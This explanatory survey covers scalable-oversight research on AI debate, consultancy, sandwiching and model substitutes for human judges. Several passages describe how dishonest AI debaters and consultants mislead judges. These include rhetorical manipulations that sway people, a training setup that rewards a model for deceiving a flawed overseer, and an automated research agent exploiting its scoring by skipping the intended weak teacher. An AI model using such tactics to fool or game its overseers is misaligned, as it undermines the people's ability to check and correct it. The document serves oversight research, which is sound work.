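# Substitutes for non-expert human judges in debate and oversight experiments

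## What does the judge do in an oversight experiment, and why replace people?

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on supervising AI systems more capable than their overseers. Developers train language models partly on human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. If these raters cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, the model can learn to produce answers that merely sound right. Researchers have therefore proposed ways to help the overseer. One is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge.

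To test an oversight method, an experimenter needs a judge who reads the material, decides which answer is correct, and could not have worked it out alone. Most of the difficulty comes from the last condition, because suitable people take time to find and train, and they have to be paid. Some people recruited as non-experts also turn out to know enough to answer without help. Many studies now use a language model as the judge instead.

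### A story the judge has not read

Two AI systems might read a short story of several thousand words and disagree about what a character called Russell fears most. One argues for "being lost and alone" and the other for "losing his mind". The judge is a layperson who has not read the story and is not allowed to. She has to pick an answer using only their arguments and the lines they choose to quote.

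This question comes from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of 6,737 multiple-choice questions on long English texts, which average about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). The researchers wanted questions that skimming would not answer, so they gave five annotators 45 seconds per question, nearly all of it with the passage in view, and gave three or five others unlimited time. They put the questions that most of the timed annotators got wrong and the untimed ones got right into a "hard" subset, about half of the total. The majority vote of people with unlimited time was right on 93.5% of a sample from the whole dataset and on 89.1% of the hard questions in that sample.

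For oversight research the attraction is practical. Take the passage away and almost anyone becomes a non-expert, while the experimenter keeps an answer key.

### Debate, consultancy and direct answering

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out debate as a game in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents see a question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, then a judge reads the exchange and names the winner. Each agent plays to maximise its chance of winning. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In their example, about where to go on holiday, one agent proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge then only has to decide whether the passport can arrive in time, without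 comparing the two places in full.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, turned the game into an experiment on hard QuALITY questions, with people as judges and, in the main condition, as debaters too. The judge began by writing down how probable she found each answer. The debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's, and from then on everyone took turns. A debater had 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be verbatim quotation, highlighted so that the judge could trust the words if not the use the debater made of them. After each round the judge gave new probabilities and either stopped or paid a small penalty to go on. Her score was

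$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

where *p* is the probability she finally gave to the correct answer and *t* the number of times she prolonged the debate. A judge who stops at 90% after two extensions scores about −0.25; one who flips a coin at the start scores −1. The logarithm makes it pay to report one's real belief. The penalty keeps the debaters from eventually quoting the entire story, at which point the judge would no longer be a non-expert.

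The same researchers introduced consultancy as a comparison to debate. A single expert argues for one answer, which is correct half of the time, and the judge asks questions until she is ready to decide. The consultant gets twice as much space per turn as a debater, so the judge has the same amount of text to read per round. There is no opponent, so comparing the two formats isolates what an opponent adds. With human experts, judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to extract key evidence from a dishonest consultant, a kind of failure that an opponent ought to prevent.

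Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which one overseer faces one better-informed system that may be misleading her. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer is in a situation with the same structure. But a consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time, which an ordinary assistant does not do, and this makes consultancy easy for debate to beat. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) gives this as a limitation of its own finding that debate beats consultancy, so it also tests open consultancy, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

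In direct answering, the judge gets only the question and the possible answers, so its score reflects what it brought to the experiment. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested two extremes on two-option QuALITY questions. A "naive" model judge, which saw only the question and answers, got 48% right, and an "expert" one with the full story got 92.5%. A naive score well above 50% would have suggested that the model might have been trained on the stories. This was a real risk because QuALITY's fiction is in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues had warned that GPT-4's training data probably included it.

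A floor and a ceiling together give a scale, the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{performance gap recovered} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

Suppose a judge is right 60% of the time alone, 90% with access to the story, and 81% after a debate. Debate has then recovered (81 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.7 of the gap. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) defined this measure for a slightly different purpose. Its baseline was a weak model, its ceiling was a strong model trained on correct answers, and its method was to train the strong model on the weak model's answers. The ratio is useful for comparing studies, but it doesn't show the size of the gap. If the baseline and ceiling are only five points apart, an error of two points in the method's score changes the ratio by 0.4.

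### Sandwiching

Hiding a text works only for questions about texts. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a more general design called sandwiching, which places a model between non-experts who do worse than the model could and experts who do better. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the result. In Cotra's example, people without medical training try to get sound health advice from a language model trained on a lot of medical research and a lot of nonsense, without asking a doctor or looking anything up.

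The result matters because it may extrapolate to experts. If a method raises non-experts to expert level, the same method might raise experts above that level, as the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains. Nobody can check this directly, because there is no one with greater expertise to grade the answers.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran the first test in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. The two tasks were exam questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school, university and professional subjects, and QuALITY questions with a five-minute limit that was too short for reading the story. The data-labelling company Surge AI supplied five participants per task, who could chat freely with a 52-billion-parameter assistant model that often made mistakes. Each participant answered 100 questions with the assistant and another 100 without it. The researchers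 used answer keys in place of the experts.

| Accuracy (%), from Bowman and colleagues | MMLU | QuALITY, 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, simple prompt | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Person with model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Weighted vote of four people with model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

A single person with the assistant outperformed both an unaided person and the model alone, closing about 55% of the gap to expert level on MMLU and 63% on QuALITY. Bowman and colleagues did not take this as proof that chatting with a model is adequate oversight. Participants sometimes accepted false claims that the model stated confidently. They also saw the correct answer after every question, feedback that no overseer of a superhuman system would have.

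Two of the study's ten participants, one in each group of five, did far too well without the assistant to serve as non-experts. The first scored 84% on MMLU, where the rest of the group averaged 57%, and the second scored 89% on QuALITY, where the rest averaged 49%. The researchers concluded that the first was unusually good at trivia and the second at speed-reading, and dropped both. They had little choice, since someone who already has the skill non-experts are meant to lack cannot play the non-expert, but removing people because of their results biases the sample.

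### Artificial sandwiching

Experiments with people are also slow. Michael and colleagues took from February to August 2023 to collect 413 debates and consultancies from 19 participants. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 annotators, trained and tested them, kept 21, and used more than a thousand hours of their time. Such experiments are not always expensive. For *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), researchers collected 400 submissions on the recruitment platform Prolific, 369 of them usable. They paid $4.50 for an expected 15 minutes, or $1,800 in total base pay. For a short task that any fluent reader can do, time is a bigger obstacle than money, especially when the protocol is still changing and every revision needs a new round of participants.

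While setting up sandwiching experiments at Anthropic, Samuel Bowman suggested a variant he called artificial sandwiching. It keeps the capable assistant and the experts or their answer key, but replaces the non-expert human with a second language model that is constrained so it can't solve the task alone. For example, a small model could judge a debate between larger ones on exam questions. Alternatively, a model that can read only a short text could cross-examine one that can read a long document, after being warned that the long-document model is not always trustworthy. Bowman estimated that setting up a study with human annotators usually takes several weeks, while testing a new strategy on models takes a few hours.

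He acknowledged that researchers who replace people with a model get no practice in working with real people and do not see the particular ways in which a model's aims differ from a person's. A more basic worry is that if the two models differ only in ability, the weaker one has a trivially correct strategy of handing over the task and accepting whatever comes back, which involves no oversight. Debate avoids this problem because one debater has the job of misleading the judge, but this means a weaker model can stand in for a person only in adversarial protocols.

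One reader who replied to the proposal thought it left out the most interesting part of sandwiching, which is getting a person's goals across to a more competent system. A debate over multiple-choice answers doesn't raise this difficulty, because the goal is the same for every question. This reader preferred to give the small model its own goal and see whether the large model could be made to serve it. Another reader thought the misaligned assistant was the real bottleneck and proposed a chess experiment in which a weak player consults a strong program that sometimes recommends a random move or, preferably, a subtly losing one. Bowman was unsure whether learning from noisy advice is a problem specific to alignment. He wanted a quick way to pilot techniques that researchers could later adapt for people.

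That purpose is hard to fulfill, and multiple-choice debates fulfill only part of it. They can show that a protocol fails with a cooperative, literate judge who has limited knowledge, but not whether a protocol that succeeds with such a judge would also succeed with a tired or stubborn person.

### A stand-in for a person, or the overseer itself

Irving and colleagues used a machine judge before the term existed. In their only experiment, two agents revealed pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that saw only those pixels. Because human time is expensive, they also suggested training a model to predict the human judge's verdicts, so that it could decide most debates. Showing the same debate to the model and the human judge tests how well the model predicts.

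A model standing in for a human judge should be right where people are right and make the mistakes they make. A model that makes fewer errors than a layperson is a bad stand-in, even if it is useful for other purposes, and so is one that has the same error rate but different weaknesses. Simulated people are now used in training as well as in tests. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes AI research agents that practise working with human simulators instead of human colleagues.

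In other work, the model judge is the actual overseer rather than an imitation of a human one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats debate mainly as a way to label rewards, in which a weaker model reads the debate and its verdict is meant to serve as the training signal for a stronger model. Such a judge does not need to resemble people, but its verdicts must be correct and stay correct when a stronger model has an incentive to mislead it.

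Confusing the two uses leads to wrong conclusions in both directions. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.61% after debates about scientific and technological discoveries, while weaker models did not correct their judgments when they served as judges. That result counts against using those models as overseers, but anyone who had used them to predict how people would do would have wrongly rejected a protocol that helped people.

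Experimenters can replace the human judge with a weaker model, a strong model told to act as if it lacks the relevant information (feigned ignorance), or a model that actually lacks it because neither its training nor its input contains it (true ignorance). The best choice depends partly on whether the debaters know more facts, reason better or have more time than the judge.

### Experiments that no longer wait for people

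The weeks a human study takes matter more now that AI agents can run alignment experiments by themselves. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 working on a problem in which a weak model, standing in for humans, teaches a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent seven days on it and recovered 0.23 of the performance gap. The agents reached 0.97 after five further days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method brought no statistically significant gain when Anthropic tried it on a production model, so the 0.97 figure overstates the progress, though the agents' speed is harder to dispute.

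In August 2026 Anthropic followed this with agents that trained models to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, one at a time. In one run targeting deception, the agents submitted more than 150 attempts. In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 solutions in 60 hours on an early version of a stronger model. At that rate it would try about 400 in three weeks, which is roughly how long it can take to set up a single study with human judges.

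These agents could work so fast because fixed tests scored them. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the paper on the August experiments, stresses that pre-specified benchmarks, not open-ended human judgment, determined whether a fix worked. Debate research can't rely on fixed tests in this way, because it studies the judge's verdict itself. Using a model as the judge is the obvious way to make this research as fast. But agents would have the same incentive to exploit the model judge as they had to exploit the scoring in the April experiment, where one agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right and skipped the weak teacher.

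## Which gap between judge and debater should a substitute reproduce?

A debate can only help a judge if the debaters have some advantage over it, and choosing a substitute judge also means choosing that advantage. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem*, an account of two pilot experiments at New York University, includes a question that makes the options easy to compare. A short Python function returns 0 for the inputs 0 and 1, and 1 for the input 2. For any larger input, it returns the sum of its values for the three preceding inputs. The judge has to say whether it returns 21 or 24 for the input 8.

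A programmer with a minute to spare can trace a piece of code through the sequence 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24 and answer 24. If the experimenter shows her the two candidate answers but hides the code, she faces a knowledge gap, because the debaters have facts or a text that she lacks. She can then only guess, however well she programs. If she sees the code but must answer within five seconds, she faces a time gap, because she could find the answer with more time. Someone who has never programmed faces a reasoning gap, because he sees everything the debaters see but can't work out the answer as well as they can, even if he studies the code all afternoon. But he can do the additions himself once a debater explains the rule in plain words.

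His case also shows that the categories overlap, because he lacks both skill and facts about Python that he could look up.

### What each gap imitates

A knowledge gap puts the judge in the position of an overseer who lacks information, such as a manager who must assess an AI agent's summary of records she will never open. Experimenters create the gap by hiding a text from the judge, as with QuALITY, or by denying the judge a search engine. The judge can still understand any line of the story that a debater quotes, so this gap does not reproduce the difficulty of material like a proof, in which a layperson may not understand a single line.

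A reasoning gap is closer than an information gap to the problem debate was meant to solve, and to the position of a patient whose two doctors read the same scan differently. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that experiments should not rely on hidden information alone, because superhuman systems will probably surpass people in many capabilities, including mathematics, logic and creativity.

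Researchers usually create a reasoning gap by using a smaller or older model as the judge, but such a judge resembles the debaters far more than a person does. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a study of models trained with feedback from a model judge, notes as a limitation that its judge and debaters had similar architectures and training data, and that a gap between people and a superhuman system may cause different kinds of failure. A judge that ranks lower on benchmarks may also already know the answer to the question being debated. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, the debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.2 was one of the weaker judges. GPT-5.2 picked the right statement 84.85% of the time before reading any debate, which left little room for debate to improve its accuracy.

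A time gap puts the judge in the position of a reviewer who has two hundred code changes to approve by Friday. Experimenters can create one by capping the judge's minutes or the length of its output, taking away its calculator or code interpreter, or switching off the hidden reasoning that many current models write before they answer. These limits don't reproduce a non-expert's inability to understand the material. A hurried expert can still recognize an error, so she needs little from a debater beyond being directed to the right line.

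Capping a model's output may also fail to create a gap. When Kenton and colleagues had their judges reason in writing before giving a verdict, accuracy stayed about the same or fell. They suspected that weak judges followed their own reasoning over the debaters' better reasoning. Those judges lacked the training in lengthy reasoning that many models now get, so the result may not apply to newer models. Still, anyone who limits a model's output should first check that the limit lowers the model's score when it works alone.

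Some researchers prefer not to isolate a single deficit. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* defends using a judge that is weaker overall, because a broad capability gap includes differences in qualities such as persuasiveness, which a gap in access to a text, tools or written reasoning would not capture. That is a fair argument if the aim is realism. However, when such a judge gets a debate wrong, it is hard to tell whether it lacked a fact or lost track of the argument.

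### Debates with and without a hidden text

The main evidence that the kind of gap changes the conclusion comes from Kenton and colleagues, whose 2024 study remains the broadest comparison. They turned nine datasets into two-option questions and sampled 128 questions from each. In three tasks, the debaters saw a text that the judge did not: stories from QuALITY, Wikipedia articles, or expert explanations of graduate-level science questions. In five "closed" tasks, the judge and debaters had the same material. These tasks covered general exam questions, common misconceptions, formal logic, grade-school maths with solutions written as code, and the same graduate-level science questions without the explanations. The ninth task added images, which both the judge and debaters could see.

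Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Each debate ran for three rounds, and each speaker had at most 150 words per turn. The study compared debate and consultancy with direct answering, with and without the text, and also tested versions in which a speaker chose its side.

Debate beat consultancy on the hidden-text and the closed tasks alike. The comparison with direct answering depended on the gap.

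| Judge, from Kenton and colleagues | Text hidden: debate against answering without the text | Same material: debate against answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues considered Gemma too weak to learn much from a debate, and on the closed tasks Gemini 1.5 Pro was at no disadvantage to the debaters. That leaves two judges that tested a reasoning gap, and only one of them gained from debate, with a result barely significant at the 5% level. Debate and direct answering did not differ significantly on the image task either. Even on the tasks where the text was hidden from judges during debate, every judge did best when it could read the text.

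The researchers read 24 closed-format debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged incorrectly. Twelve came from the logic task, where a question might give "Fae is a cat" and a list of rules, then ask what follows about Fae. In 11 of these, the judge made the logical error itself, often after the losing debater had pointed out the flaw in the opponent's case. More evidence would not have helped in these cases, because the judge already had the evidence and could not use it. The other 12 debates, on common misconceptions, failed in more varied ways. In half of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater picked the reading that suited its answer.

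For open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues selected the sessions in which the consultant happened to defend the answer it would have given on its own. Judges found these consultants equally convincing whether they were right or wrong. In the matching version of debate, one debater defends its own answer and an opponent defends the other. Judges followed the first debater less often than they followed the consultant, so they were slightly less accurate when it was right and much more accurate when it was wrong.

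Overall accuracy does not clearly favour debate here. On hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate with a consultant that chose its own side than in the matching debates, and on the other tasks the two were about equal. The case for debate depends on how the judge's verdicts affect training. If a judge approves a model's mistakes as readily as its correct answers, training on those verdicts will reinforce the mistakes, so accuracy on the mistakes matters more than its share of the overall average.

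Later experiments have also used tasks where judge and debaters see the same material, and their results vary with the size of the gap. Elasky and Nakasako paired GPT-5-mini as debater with GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B, on programming problems and visual puzzles. Debate did not meaningfully improve on a matched consultancy. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal used stronger models in *When does debate help a weak judge?* and report gains on code and logic for every pair whose judge was above a certain level of capability, including Claude Opus 4.6 debating before Opus 4.5. So Kenton and colleagues' mixed results do not mean that debate generally fails when the judge is weaker at reasoning than the debaters.

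The judge's level can change which protocol looks best. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a format in which two consultants work through their differences step by step towards a consensus. The collaborative format beat debate by 6.3% on average with the weakest judge, but lost to it by 3.7% and 2.8% with two stronger ones. An experimenter who tested only one of these judges might therefore have recommended the wrong protocol for a different overseer.

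### Judges who cannot program

The New York University pilots tried to create a reasoning gap using human judges. The team hired five non-programmers who had already worked on the debate experiments of Khan and colleagues, and showed them a Python function, an input and two possible outputs. Each person judged two debates and two consultancies per pilot, and could use a search engine to check claims about Python.

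Consultancy served as a baseline and as a test of the experiment itself. A dishonest consultant who knows far more than the judge should often convince the judge of the wrong answer. If this rarely happens, the consultant's supposed expertise gives it no power over the judge, and an opposing debater would have little to correct. The team therefore wanted to see low judge accuracy under consultancy before drawing conclusions from the debates.

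In the first pilot, which used GPT-4 Turbo as the speaker and fairly easy functions, judges were right in all 10 consultancies and in 8 of 10 debates. One function counted the sentences beginning with "I" in the text "Hello world". A consultant that had to defend the wrong answer, 1, appealed to the function's "abstract evaluative condition", and the judge saw that it had no real argument. Another judge reported having worked through a computation step by step, so for that question at least, the gap between judge and debater had closed.

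Both wrong verdicts in the debates concerned the same function, which looks like a routine for converting a number to another base. The number 8 is 22 in base 3, but the function returns 222 because it subtracts where a correct conversion would divide. Noticing this requires following the code line by line, so someone who trusts the general description will get the answer wrong. This question is a better example of a reasoning gap than most of the others in the pilot.

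For the second pilot, the team switched to harder functions and to Claude 3 Opus. Judges were right in 9 of 10 consultancies and again in 8 of 10 debates. Opus refused to take part if the instructions hinted at misleading anyone, and on easy questions it sometimes changed sides and argued for the correct answer. The team removed the hints and gave the dishonest speaker a doctored record of the program's execution, which helped only slightly. Judges seem to have been able to tell when the consultant was lying, since on average they put a probability of 87.5% on the correct answer when the consultant argued against it and 65.6% when the consultant argued for it.

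Each pilot had ten sessions per format, too few to rank debate against consultancy, and *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* explicitly does not treat the results as evidence against debate. The team dropped the project because it had no persuasive dishonest model. A gap in expertise matters only if the debaters can exploit it, and these models had been trained in ways that discouraged deception. The judges' searches didn't help either. Judges made about one or two per session, and sometimes entered only a variable's name. In principle, a dishonest speaker could have invented a consistent false version of Python that only a well-chosen search would have exposed.

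The consultancy test has its own weakness when the judge is a model. *Empirical Progress on Debate* mentions that the model judge in Khan and colleagues' experiments believed the consultant about 90% of the time. Since a consultant argues for the wrong answer in half of the sessions, a judge that nearly always agrees will score close to 50% whether or not it could have answered the question. Low accuracy then shows that the judge is credulous, so to establish a reasoning gap, the experimenter also needs to show that the judge scores low when working alone and that the debaters score high.

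### Tasks on which models already differ

The New York team considered using a model as the judge, but saw that the better a model is at judging, the more likely it is to know the answers. One response is to look for tasks on which existing models differ enough for one to judge another.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides material for this search. It contains five datasets of long solutions and arguments, some sound and some flawed, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, a constructed language with a strict formal grammar. Experts checked the material and recorded where or how it went wrong. The flaws have different origins. In the medical dataset, they are GPT-4's own mistakes, on questions selected so that it got 80% of them wrong. For a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4 drafted deceptive solutions, and specialists reworked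 165 of them so that a non-expert with internet access might still believe them.

The researchers then asked five models first to say whether a solution was correct and then to identify the error. Artificial sandwiching requires a natural gap, where one model does badly, another does clearly better, and the experts or the best model do better still. Telling correct programs from faulty ones and identifying the errors in medical reasoning both showed this gap.

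Models did not always rank the same on both tasks. GPT-4o was about as good as the leading models at telling correct science solutions from flawed ones, but well behind them at identifying the flaw. A judge like this might reject a bad argument for the wrong reason. A study that scores only verdicts would miss that, but an experimenter can use the annotations to check for it.

Experts do not always judge more accurately than models. A single clinician classified only 57.7% of the medical solutions correctly, and almost all the models did better. For Lojban, the expert's description of an error matched the reference 86.7% of the time, and every model scored well below that. The models tested date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may have closed the Lojban gap, so anyone using the datasets today has to test current models before treating one as a non-expert. Recchia and colleagues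 caution that a model trained to deceive or to win debates may make different kinds of errors from those in their collection.

### Overseers with programmed flaws

Measuring the gap still doesn't explain why the weaker model fails. To know exactly why, researchers replaced the judge with a few lines of code in experiments based on the party game CodeNames. In the game, one player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to the "good" words on the table and away from the "bad" ones. The simplified version had six good words and four bad ones. The partner was a fixed program that guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue and stopped at the first bad one. The true score was the number of good words it found.

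Llama 2 7B, a language model, learned to give clues by maximising the score an overseer assigned. The overseer could ask the guessing program which of two words was closer to the clue. A flawless overseer compares all the words that matter and predicts the true score. The researchers could make the overseer lazy, so it did not go through the good words, or negligent, so it skipped some of the bad ones. Both flaws resemble a time gap because the overseer is able to make the missing comparisons but doesn't.

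In a version of consultancy, the clue-giver named the words it was aiming at, and the overseer only had to check those, which made up for laziness. In a version of debate, a second model, the critic, also named a bad word that the partner would supposedly pick too early, which made up for negligence. The overseer needed 8.96 comparisons per clue without help, 4.52 with the list of targets, and 2.25 with the critic. Neither form of help corrected a biased overseer, one that misjudges the similarity of two words even when it looks at them.

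To see how far each arrangement would hold, the researchers rewarded the clue-giver for deceiving the overseer:

$$R = R_o + \alpha\,(R_o - R_r)$$

Here $R_o$ is the reward from the flawed overseer, $R_r$ is the reward that a flawless one would have given, and α sets how much the model gains from the difference. When the overseer had no assistance, an α of 0.375 lowered the true score by about 0.65 points but the overseer's own estimate by only 0.05, so the overseer missed most of the decline in clue quality. When the clue-giver had to name its targets, the true score fell by about 0.3 only with a more serious flaw in the overseer and an α of 0.75.

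An experiment like this needs a known flaw because, without $R_r$, it can't reward deception precisely or measure it. The known flaw also shows which part of the overseer's job a protocol takes over, which gives a reason to expect the same protocol to work elsewhere. But the researchers conceded that the code fully determined one of their main results, which was that each protocol either removed a flaw completely or left it untouched. People's flaws have no specification, and they vary with mood and subject. The programmed overseer also reads no prose, so a clue-giver could not sway it with a confident tone or tire it with a long argument.

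### From a hidden text to a hard problem

Success with a hidden text shows that opposing debaters can bring out the relevant evidence and that a judge can weigh evidence she understands. It may not show that she followed the debate. Kenton and colleagues point out that in the earlier QuALITY results of Khan and colleagues, extra rounds did not make judges more accurate, and verified quotations alone worked better than quotations combined with arguments. If the judges relied mainly on the quotations, they had little need to assess rebuttals, which is their main task under a reasoning gap. There is also usually no counterpart to the quotation checker under a reasoning gap. Software can confirm that a sentence appears in a story, but it cannot confirm that the design of a clinical trial supports its conclusion.

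Similarly, judges may not always become more accurate as debaters improve. Kenton and colleagues saw clear gains in judge accuracy with better debaters on the hidden-text tasks, but on the closed tasks, debaters differed much less in skill and the judge's accuracy varied much less. They suggest that judges depend more on debaters for information they can't get elsewhere. A smaller replication on 100 grade-school maths questions, with four judges and seven debaters, found no link between how persuasive the debaters were and how accurate the judges were.

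Researchers need to sort failures by cause before generalising from experiments that hide the text from the judge. If a debater wins by quoting selectively, the problem may disappear once the judge can see all the material and look for what was left out, but a judge that misunderstands a plain quotation will probably do no better with a proof.

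## How do non-expert people judge AI debates?

Anyone who wants to use a model in place of a layperson first needs to know how laypeople judge debates. The earliest experiments suggested that debates help them very little.

### Arguments that did not help

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 freelance writers to read QuALITY stories and argue for assigned answers. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge picked a correct answer they had defended and 50 cents for an incorrect one, since wrong answers are harder to defend.

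The judges were 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They had 90 seconds per question with the whole story on screen, enough time to search it but not to read it. In one condition they saw only the story, in another they also saw the quotations for both answers, and in a third they saw the arguments as well.

About half of the questions had a wrong answer that both hurried and careful readers had found tempting. On these, judges were right 68.0% of the time with the story alone, 73.3% with the quotations, and 71.7% with the quotations and arguments. The order was the same for the other questions. So the quotations improved accuracy, and adding the arguments did not improve it further. In a survey afterwards, 21 of 91 judges wrote that they had ignored the arguments, either from the beginning or after finding them too misleading. These judges were no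 more or less accurate than the others.

One possible explanation for the earlier result was that nobody had answered the arguments. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added a commissioned counter-argument to each one. The researchers recruited 32 judges, kept the 16 who did best in a pilot, and raised the time limit to five minutes per judgment. Judges could also abstain, and the bonuses made this worthwhile for anyone less than 60% sure, a threshold later raised to 75%.

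| Final judgments (%), from Parrish and colleagues | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotations, 60% threshold | 74.8 | 17.5 | 7.7 |
| With arguments and counter-arguments, 60% threshold | 72.2 | 20.7 | 7.1 |
| Story and quotations, 75% threshold | 66.7 | 13.7 | 19.6 |
| With arguments and counter-arguments, 75% threshold | 64.7 | 13.3 | 22.0 |

None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was significant. Weak writing is an unlikely cause, because research team members who read the stories rated the quality of the arguments above 7 out of 10 on average. The bonuses changed people's behaviour far more than the debate did. Some judges said they had avoided abstaining in the pilot because they disliked appearing indecisive, a motive that an experimenter would not think to build into a model judge.

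### Judges who could not look at the story

A year later, Michael and colleagues used the same dataset and reported that debate did help. It had a ten-point advantage over consultancy, which was only just significant (p = 0.04) across 154 debates and 96 consultancies. They attribute the difference from the earlier studies partly to the length of the debates. Their debaters had to expect another round as long as the judge was unconvinced, which makes lying riskier. Judges could also question the debaters and never saw the story, whereas the earlier judges could skim it and may have had little reason to attend to the arguments.

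The results probably differ mainly because Michael and colleagues hid the story from their judges. A judge who can search the text gets about two-thirds of the questions right before reading any arguments. Michael and colleagues' judges started with almost no information, and in 91% of debates they initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Parrish and colleagues also compared arguments with no arguments, while Michael and colleagues compared two debaters with one consultant. Both results can be true if an opponent protects the judge from a dishonest adviser but the arguments add little to well-chosen quotations. Nobody in the 2023 experiment judged from the quotations alone, so its results don't show how much the arguments contributed.

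Debate's advantage over consultancy also depended on who was debating. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, judges were right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies, not a significant difference. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer as a consultant and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge in 40% of cases. GPT-4 also debated poorly, and about a third of what it quoted in debates repeated passages it had already used. Khan and colleagues later found that debate beat consultancy for human judges with AI debaters too, a result mentioned in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*.

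These judges were unusual. Twelve of the 19 participants were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. They were non-experts only in that they had not read the story. Most also worked as debaters in other sessions, so they knew from practice how a dishonest debater hides a weak point. Judges without that experience would probably have missed more.

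Human judges made mistakes that a substitute would have to reproduce. Michael and colleagues sorted the errors in about two dozen debates that judges got wrong, allowing several causes per debate. In 38% of them, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25%, the judge stopped after a single round, before anyone could refute a lie, and in another 8% the judge stopped immediately after changing her mind. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, so the judges were not always solely to blame.

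Human judges were also overconfident when they were most certain. In debates between humans, answers they gave at least 95% probability were right 88% of the time. At lower confidence, they tended to be underconfident in debates and overconfident in consultancies. A model judge could match their overall accuracy without sharing any of these habits, and it would then mispredict how people respond to a debater who exploits those habits.

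### Debates written to exploit the reader

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu et al., October 2026), from Brown University, tests such exploitation directly, using four short detective stories with known culprits. In one, a diamond necklace disappears during a cocktail party. One side accuses Fiona Duncan, whose high heels leave dents in the carpet, and the other accuses Colonel Barrow, whose baggy suit has large pockets. Language models wrote the debates, in which each side recounted the facts, made its accusation and gave a rebuttal. The judges had not read the story.

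Each story had one ordinary debate and 16 manipulated ones, for a total of 68 debates. In each manipulated debate, one side used one of four techniques: anchoring (repeatedly returning to the facts it had presented at the start), verbosity (padding its case with extra detail), jargon (using technical or legalistic language), or a logical fallacy, such as a false choice between two explanations. Half of the manipulations supported the side accusing the true culprit and half supported the other side, so the researchers could separate the effect of the rhetoric from that of the truth.

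Each of 369 participants judged a single debate. The manipulations shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) towards the side that used them. This shift is half the difference between how often people chose the first speaker when that speaker used the manipulation (66.9%) and when the opponent did (49.7%). In the ordinary debates, 70.8% chose the first speaker, so in the raw figures manipulation helped only the second speaker. However, only 72 people judged the ordinary debates, which is too few to draw a firm conclusion about this asymmetry.

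The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity. None was individually significant, and each was based on about 75 people. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that manipulative rhetoric sways human judges, but it does not show which techniques experimenters should worry about.

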